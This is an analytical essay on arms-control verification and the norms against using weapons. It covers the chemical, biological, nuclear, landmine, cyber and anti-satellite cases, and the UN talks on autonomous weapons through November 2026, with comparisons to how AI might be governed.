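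Assigning blame for the chemical attacks in Syria became a political fight. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify who was responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and that November Russia vetoed an extension of its work. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for more attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures left a public record of who had done what, but they did not disarm Bashar al-Assad's government. After it fell in December 2024, its successor began letting inspectors into sites that Assad had never declared.

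Novichok is a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists designed. In September 2017, the OPCW verified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. In March 2018, according to the British government, Russian military intelligence officers used Novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after handling the perfume bottle in which the attackers had carried the poison. Russia denied responsibility. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity, but its inspections were designed to find tonnes of material and had little chance of finding one bottle. The treaty's purpose test already banned Novichok as a weapon, although members did not add the agents to the treaty's schedules until 2019.

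Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats over Salisbury, but somebody used another Novichok agent on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. He survived. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, and Navalny died in prison in 2024. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury agent and a chemical believed to have killed Navalny, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports. If the British account is right, sanctions have not deterred the Russian state, though they may deter a chemist who wants to travel or bank abroad.

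### A biological ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germ weapons were slow and unreliable and might infect the side using them, and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Britain had proposed banning biological weapons separately because a chemical ban would take longer. The low military value of biological weapons made the treaty banning them easy to sign, but it gave Western governments little reason to insist on inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

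The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and soon expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug industry, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western officials learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

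Inspectors might not have settled the matter. American and British experts toured four of the institutes in 1991 and left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts offered a peaceful explanation for almost everything. In 1992 the three governments agreed on further visits, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed to visitors, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years.

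Iraq's programme is the best evidence that biological inspections can work. UN inspectors discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors' arithmetic was much the same as in the ink factory, and it worked because Iraq wanted enough germs to fill bombs. But Iraq had also just lost a war and had to accept inspections that few governments would agree to freely.

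In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the biological ban may be impossible. They are probably right about a small secret laboratory. For a programme on the scale of Iraq's or the Soviet Union's, the obstacle is how much access governments would have to give inspectors.

### The protocol of 2001

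From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have given the biological treaty its own inspectors. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and highest-security laboratories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. He argued that it would not help catch cheats, because the same equipment and germs can be used for peaceful and hostile purposes. He also argued that it would put American biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk, and could weaken the export controls that the United States and its allies ran together.

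The protocol's supporters, including many of America's European allies, accepted that visits could not prove that a laboratory was not working on weapons. But they thought a cheat would still have to maintain a false story in front of experts, and suspicious governments would have a lawful way to investigate. Both sides could find support in Project Clear Vision, the American work on copies of Soviet bomblets that journalists revealed in September 2001. Visits might have exposed a secret defence project, as Mahley feared, but without them other countries had no way to judge whether the project was defensive.

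The objection about trade secrets was stronger for biological inspections than it had been for chemical ones. An inspector who swabs a chemical plant leaves with a trace of a product, but one who swabs a drug plant might leave with a living strain of bacteria that took years to develop and that a rival could grow. The American drug makers' association opposed random visits.

Visits would also have done little to stop a lone insider. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though some scientists doubt this. If the FBI is right, an inspector visiting the laboratory would have seen him doing his normal work.

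### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Members of the biological treaty set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it, and put verification back on the agenda. According to the Arms Control Association (2024), the subject revived partly because Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thinks AI cannot solve the verification problem by itself, but saw the speech as a rare opportunity after decades of American reluctance. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a long-time observer of the talks, notes that the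 United States published no paper explaining the plan.

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave more detail at an American event in Geneva on 15 December, advertised in UNODA's flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports to other members, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

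These uses could help, but they would not replace inspectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the world's 10,000 biological laboratories secretly work on weapons. An AI system that studies publications, purchases and satellite pictures catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About one in 57 of the 509 or so flagged laboratories would then be working on weapons, compared with one in 1,000 of all laboratories. Somebody would still have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the treaty gives nobody the right to do so. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concludes that AI can improve how members compare information but cannot create a system they have not agreed to.

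The working group ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. By February 2026 delegates agreed that the next review conference should set up another group, on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its task. Some insisted that only legally binding measures could work, while others also wanted to consider voluntary ones. The United States wanted verification to cover only the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that other countries wanted it to also cover the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation. These countries have long complained that richer states refuse to sell them equipment, and NTI's *Biological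 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export controls were still deeply contested in August.

The support office had three staff when members created it in 2006 and has had four since 2023. In February delegates agreed to enlarge it but left the number of new posts blank.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). No government is bound by any paragraph until all governments accept the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned the words "legally binding". The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 review conference warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next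 review conference will follow in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, governments will still have to hold further talks on verification, and inspections will remain a long way off.

### Which of these causes apply to AI?

Neither physical ease of checking nor good political timing was enough by itself to secure an agreement. Diplomats discussed a chemical ban for about 20 years. The chemicals changed little in that time, but the breakthrough came after the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in 1987. Negotiators worked on the biological protocol for most of the 1990s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good, and it still failed.

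| Cause | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces and quantities | Tonnes of material and lasting residues | A small sample that multiplies | Files that anyone can copy, though training the largest models takes many chips |
| Concentration of production | Thousands of plants, with large ones needed for an arsenal | Small laboratories in most countries | A few companies train frontier models, but anyone can run an open-weight one |
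| Military value | Limited, since troops can wear protection | Low, in the view of Western governments in 1972 | High, and spread over many tasks |
| Industry's interest | Firms helped to write the rules | Drug makers feared losing strains | A developer's most valuable secret is a file that a thief could copy |
| Political timing | End of the Cold War | Cold War in 1972, a sceptical US government in 2001 | Rivalry between the United States and China |

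Training a large AI model resembles chemical production because it needs a great deal of equipment in a few places. After training, AI is closer to biology, because people can copy a model and spread it as they could a culture of germs. Managed access would also be harder than in a chemical plant unless inspectors could test a model without being able to take it away.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement to stop people using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The biological treaty's record supports his view if such an agreement depends on finding every misuse. The record is weaker evidence against rules for the few companies that train the largest models, because inspectors would know where to start.

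AI has more military value than chemical or biological weapons. In 1972 governments accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. A state that gave up an important military use of AI would lose much more if its rival cheated, so it would probably demand stricter checks than the chemical treaty provides.

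## Do norms against using a weapon hold without inspections?

States have often refrained from using a weapon even though nobody inspected their stocks. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and in the Second World War the armies in Europe largely left their poison gas in storage. But Iraq used gas against Iran for years, and governments often break the norms on cyber attacks that they agreed to at the UN in 2015. Norms mostly held where everybody could see a breach and tell who was responsible, and where states gave up little by complying or were likely to face retaliation for a breach.

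A rule against using a weapon, such as a ban on firing gas shells at soldiers, doesn't need inspectors because the effects of a breach are visible. But a government that keeps the shells could use them at any time, so something other than a lack of weapons has to restrain it.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages, the first of which is persuasion by campaigners. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, later helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and had to win over commanders who regarded captured doctors as spoils of war.

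If enough governments accept a norm, others follow quickly, partly because their leaders want to belong and to look legitimate. This "cascade" rarely starts before about a third of states have joined. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, even where there was no pressure at home. Which states join early also matters. A campaign against landmines gains a good deal from the support of France or Britain, mine producers that backed a ban in 1997, but little from that of a country that never made or used mines.

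In the last stage, officials comply out of habit. For example, armies no longer debate whether enemy medics deserve protection, though some soldiers still shoot at them.

The one-third threshold is a tentative generalisation, and many campaigns never reach it. Habit is also hard to detect. If governments never discuss using a weapon, the norm may be so strong that the idea doesn't occur to them, or the weapon may be of no use to them. Much of the debate over nuclear weapons is about which explanation is right.

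### The nuclear taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong as well as risky. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not easily explain why the United States did not use them against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, since neither had the bomb. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them.

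The rival view is that nuclear weapons were dangerous to use and offered little military benefit. Two American assessments support this view, and neither depended on a moral objection. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon on the Vietnam War concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against guerrillas scattered through forests, whereas American bases would make excellent targets if the other side obtained such weapons. North Vietnam's ally, the Soviet Union, already had them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert and decided they were impractical.

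T. V. Paul takes a position between the two in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He argues that leaders hold back largely because breaking a long record of restraint would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent. Leaders could abandon such a tradition if the stakes were high enough, whereas a true taboo would stop them from even considering nuclear use. The evidence fits a tradition better, because American officials repeatedly considered it. But Tannenwald is still partly right, since using the bomb would damage a country's reputation only if others thought it was wrong.

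Russia's war in Ukraine has not settled the argument. In autumn 2022, American officials warned of "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used a nuclear weapon. That November, President Xi Jinping of China, Russia's most important partner, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Russia did not use one, but outsiders cannot tell which warning mattered, or whether President Putin ever meant to use one.

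### Would the public object?

Survey experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in history by changing one detail of a story and keeping the rest the same. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave a sample of Americans a story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and asked whether to destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

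In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). Respondents read a mock news article in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the fighting stalls after 10,000 American soldiers have died. The president can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Respondents read about different kinds of strike, and *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (The National Interest, 2017) gives the share who preferred each one to continuing the invasion.

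| Strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

The conventional strike and the smaller nuclear strike would kill the same number of civilians, so the gap of about 11 percentage points between them roughly measures aversion to nuclear weapons themselves.

In the best-known result, 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 soldiers, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). But this figure counts everyone who would support the president's decision to strike, including people who would have preferred an invasion. Responses also depend on the options offered. When the researchers included a diplomatic settlement, 41.1%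 chose it and 40.3% chose the nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reused the Iran story in 2024 with 2,957 paid volunteers and varied the number of American soldiers at risk. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8% when the story gave no figure for military deaths, and 50% when it predicted 40,000. In another comparison, 27.6% of respondents chose a strike that would kill two million people over the ground war. When the researchers added the option of a strike that would kill 100,000, the share choosing either strike rose to 40%. A president might be influenced in the same way if advisers list a dreadful option next to an even worse one. Support was lower than in 2015, but the volunteers were not a representative sample, so the difference does not show that Americans have changed their minds.

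Americans are not unusual in this. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), compared them with people in Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with the French and Americans about equal. In each country, a majority or close to it would support using nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones, though support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes a separate Israeli experiment in which people were more likely to support a nuclear strike after being reminded of their own mortality.

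These surveys are much weaker evidence of what a president would do. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios leave out the real political stakes, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that research on public attitudes is a theoretically weak guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the military chiefs in the Iran story gave no opinion, whereas real foreign policy experts would probably speak out. Reid Pauly's 2018 study found that American officials and experts who played Cold War wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in an imaginary war.

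A president might also worry about opinion abroad. Schwartz (2024) quotes an early Cold War prediction that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just. The surveys do support Sagan and Valentino's narrower conclusion that American public opinion would probably not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb.

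### Poison gas after 1925

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production or storage, and it had no inspectors or penalties. Many members, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons, so in practice the protocol was largely a promise not to use gas first.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that gas is no more terrible than other weapons, so its cruelty cannot explain why states singled it out. He attributes the taboo partly to the association of gas with poison, which the laws of war already prohibited. Others think armies held back because the enemy also had gas and because it was not very useful, since troops who used it would have had to advance through it. In 1942, for example, Churchill warned that Britain would drop gas on Germany if Germany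 used it against the Soviet Union. Moral scruples are unlikely to explain Germany's restraint in battle, since its government murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in extermination camps.

The war in the Pacific is better evidence for a taboo. By 1945 Japan could hardly have retaliated against a gas attack, and the United States had not yet ratified the protocol. Some American planners wanted to use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. But President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and it never did.

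The later breaches support the deterrence explanation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran from 1983, all against opponents with little or no gas. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that gas had been used against Iranian troops, but the Security Council did not name Iraq until 1986 and imposed no sanctions for the attacks. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Syria's government also continued its chemical attacks after investigators had identified it. Proof of who was responsible did little to protect victims when no powerful state was prepared to stop the attacks.

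### Landmines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when somebody steps on or near them. It goes further than a ban on use alone, because members may not make or keep the mines either, but it has no permanent inspectors. Members report on their stocks every year, and campaigners collect evidence of use. The ban spread quickly once a third of states supported it, from about 60 supporters in May 1997 to 122 signatories in December.

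The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine-ban convention, but the norm affected some countries outside it. After the Gulf War of 1991 the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines, and in 2014 it adopted most of the convention's limits everywhere except Korea. Legal exports of the mines nearly stopped worldwide. However, few governments in the late 1990s expected an invasion, so giving up mines was a small sacrifice for them.

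Giving up anti-personnel mines looked riskier after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and its troops laid mines on an enormous scale. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine was a member of the convention banning them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention on 27 December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus.

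The five governments that left the treaty argue that a small army needs mines to slow down a larger one that uses them freely. Opponents reply that mines delay a well-equipped army only briefly and can kill civilians for decades. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so geography alone does not explain the withdrawals. The five gave the required six months' notice and defended their decision in public, which suggests that they still took the norm seriously even as they left.

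### Cyber attacks

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly endorsed them by consensus, and all members reaffirmed them in 2021. Under these norms, a state should not unlawfully damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. It should also not knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks.

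In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that American officials put at $10 billion. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had hidden in US energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. Even if the agencies are right, gaining hidden access to a network does not itself damage it, so governments can disagree about whether it breaks the norm.

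Attributing a cyberattack means establishing who carried it out and on whose behalf. Investigators compare the attacker's code, servers and working habits with those in earlier attacks. This may identify a group, but linking it to a government often requires intercepted messages or an informant, which intelligence agencies do not want to reveal. Attackers also plant false clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian officers.

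The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied it, and other governments could not check all the evidence. Supporters of the eleven norms say they at least give victims agreed grounds for complaint. Sceptics think governments accepted the norms because they were voluntary and left plenty of room for spying. The frequent attacks support the sceptics, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without the norms.

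In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups on cybersecurity with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It holds regular meetings of all members and has one group for specific problems and another for helping countries build their defences. It decides by consensus and has no power to investigate an attack or say who was responsible. The United States and its allies have preferred to apply the existing rules first, while Russia wants a binding treaty, which would not by itself make attackers easier to identify.

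### Anti-satellite missile tests

A missile attack on a satellite is much easier to trace than a cyber attack. In November 2021 a Russian anti-satellite missile test created more than 1,500 trackable fragments, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth's surface, and more than 30 states have since made similar pledges. Talks on banning the weapons themselves had failed decades earlier.

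That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same promise. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, the United States voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

Russia and China objected that the American pledge not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests does not restrict the missiles themselves. They are right, but this is also why the pledge needs no inspectors. The United States gave up little by making it, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and debris from any country's test endangers American satellites. No state carried out a destructive test in the three years after the pledge, but earlier tests were often years apart, so this is weak evidence that the norm is working.

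### When restraint held

Judged by visibility, cost and the likely response, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Could others see a breach and identify the culprit? | Cost of restraint | Likely response to a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | Yes | Usually low | Severe if the victim or its ally has the bomb | No use in war |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Low | Retaliation in kind | Little battlefield use |
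| Gas in the Iran–Iraq War | Yes | High for Iraq | Weak | Repeated use by Iraq |
| Landmines | Often | Low at first, higher near Russia after 2022 | Mostly criticism | Wide restraint, then withdrawals |
| Cyber attacks | Often slowly, and with disputed evidence | High | Uncertain | Frequent breaches |
| Anti-satellite missile tests | Yes | Low for most states that made the pledge | Mostly criticism | No destructive test in the first three years |

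Visible breaches and reliable attribution mattered because they let other states respond, but Iraq's gas attacks show that they were not enough by themselves. Where a state had little to lose by restraint, criticism was often enough to support the norm, as it was for landmines before 2022. Once a government thought restraint might lose it a war, it needed a stronger reason to hold back, usually the fear that its enemy would use the same weapon in return. These judgements of what states had to lose rely partly on hindsight, and six cases cannot prove a general rule.

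Retaliation also depends on knowing whether somebody has broken the rule. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce this way than a ban on gas, because a bomb crater does not show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

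## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons?

States have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on the principle that people stay responsible for using them, but they have not agreed to ban any. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of experts two more years to write rules but did not decide whether those rules would be binding. Governments have also issued several voluntary declarations on military AI, but neither the United States nor China signed the latest.

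### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition leaves unclear how much a person must decide beforehand for the choice of target to count as human. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The American armed forces call the missile semi-autonomous if a soldier picks out one tank and fires the missile at it, but autonomous if the soldier sends it to circle over an area and attack a tank it finds there.

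The American definition therefore depends on what people leave the weapon to do, not on how sophisticated it is, as the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explains. A weapon can even be autonomous without AI, because engineers can program it with fixed rules, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?* (lethal autonomous weapons systems).

| Weapon or software | What a person decides | What the machine decides | Autonomous by the American definition? |
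|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Which target to hit, and when | Little beyond how to fly steadily | No |
| Decision-support software | Whether to approve each target | Which targets to suggest | No |
| Missile fired at a chosen tank | Which tank to hit, and when | How to steer towards it | No, semi-autonomous |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | Which incoming missiles to shoot | Yes, but supervised |
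| Loitering munition that hunts radars | The search area and type of target | Which radar to hit, and when | Yes |

Militaries automated air defence early because missiles leave little time to react. One flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 15 kilometres to a ship in 50 seconds. In the late 1950s, an American radar network called SAGE tracked aircraft and showed operators which defences could reach them. The operators gave the order (CNAS 2021). Later systems could carry out every step themselves. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode, and few governments want to ban them.

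Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, can be autonomous or semi-autonomous. Some send video to a soldier who picks the target, while Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the radio link. Such drones are semi-autonomous by the American test if a soldier has already chosen the target.

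Decision-support software falls outside the definition because it only advises, but that distinction may matter little if people approve almost everything it suggests. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli army replied that its analysts were required to check targets independently. If the officers are right, the software did most of the selecting, even though people made the final decisions.

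Some governments have preferred a much narrower definition. In 2018 China described autonomous weapons as ones that nobody can control or stop after launch, that kill indiscriminately and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so states would lose little by banning it. The United States had thought a definition unnecessary, but by 2024 it had concluded that governments disagreed about future rules partly because they had different weapons in mind.

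The experts finally agreed on a description in September 2026. The chair's wording covers weapons and connected technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system" (Sari, 2026). The agreed text leaves out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That exclusion fits the missile fired at a chosen tank. Governments could still argue about whether the description covers the ship's gun, since they may disagree on whether a supervisor who could stop it, but doesn't, has intervened.

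### Ban some, restrict the rest

The leading proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, and all those that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

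The main argument for protecting people from autonomous weapons is that a soldier can quickly stop being a lawful target. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a machine would have to recognise both conditions. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a serious risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

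The Red Cross would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank is nearly always a lawful target, but a bus that is a lawful target while carrying troops may carry schoolchildren later the same day. A program that recognises only the shape of a bus cannot distinguish the two cases. Armies could object that this rule would make autonomous weapons much less useful against insurgents, who often fight from ordinary pickup trucks.

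The Red Cross also wants limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can get at most 10 kilometres from its launch point in six minutes, and its user may know who is in that area. After two hours it could be 200 kilometres away, and the user would know much less about what it might hit.

### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW is a 1980 treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often point to its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because governments banned those weapons before any army had used them in war. A protocol binds only the members that join it. Members also decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

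Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 the group agreed on eleven general principles, including that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. Attempts to start treaty negotiations failed at the 2021 review conference. A 2023 draft treaty from 14 governments, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, did not lead to negotiations either.

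Later in 2023 CCW members told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A Dutch diplomat called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It let governments work on the contents of a treaty without saying that they were writing one. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later 76 countries held this view, including 70 CCW members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

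Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubted that the experts would reach consensus. They reached it on 4 September 2026, partly by removing text that some governments disliked. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The Red Cross had called several of these requirements essential in its August paper.

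The agreed elements still include useful precautions. They say that armies should use autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. Armies should also be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's judgement too readily. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that even Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said the text affirmed the need for human control, which she called the decisive point.

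But governments disagree about what human control requires, so a government could accept the agreed words and change very little about its weapons. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September meeting.

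### The November 2026 decision

States brought rival proposals for the experts' next task to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The United States wanted a non-binding document, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. 日本時事新聞 compares the states' papers with the result.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
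|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

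Under the adopted text (CCW/CONF.VII/11), the experts will "elaborate" an instrument that explains how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how armies should follow them. The text does not use the word "negotiate". The experts will also consider whether those laws need to develop further. In 2028 they will recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The experts decide by consensus, so any member could keep that recommendation out of their report.

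The new mandate goes a little further than the old one because the experts will now write the instrument itself, not just its elements. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". But the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross said members had missed an opportunity.

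Accounts differ on who blocked a stronger mandate. Anews says the opponents reportedly included the United States and Russia. Khaama Press, relaying a Reuters report, adds Israel. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss report that names only the United States "among others". The conference's final document names nobody. The American position is the best documented, since the United States argued in writing for a non-binding text. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Members also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and the final document does not identify who objected to those either.

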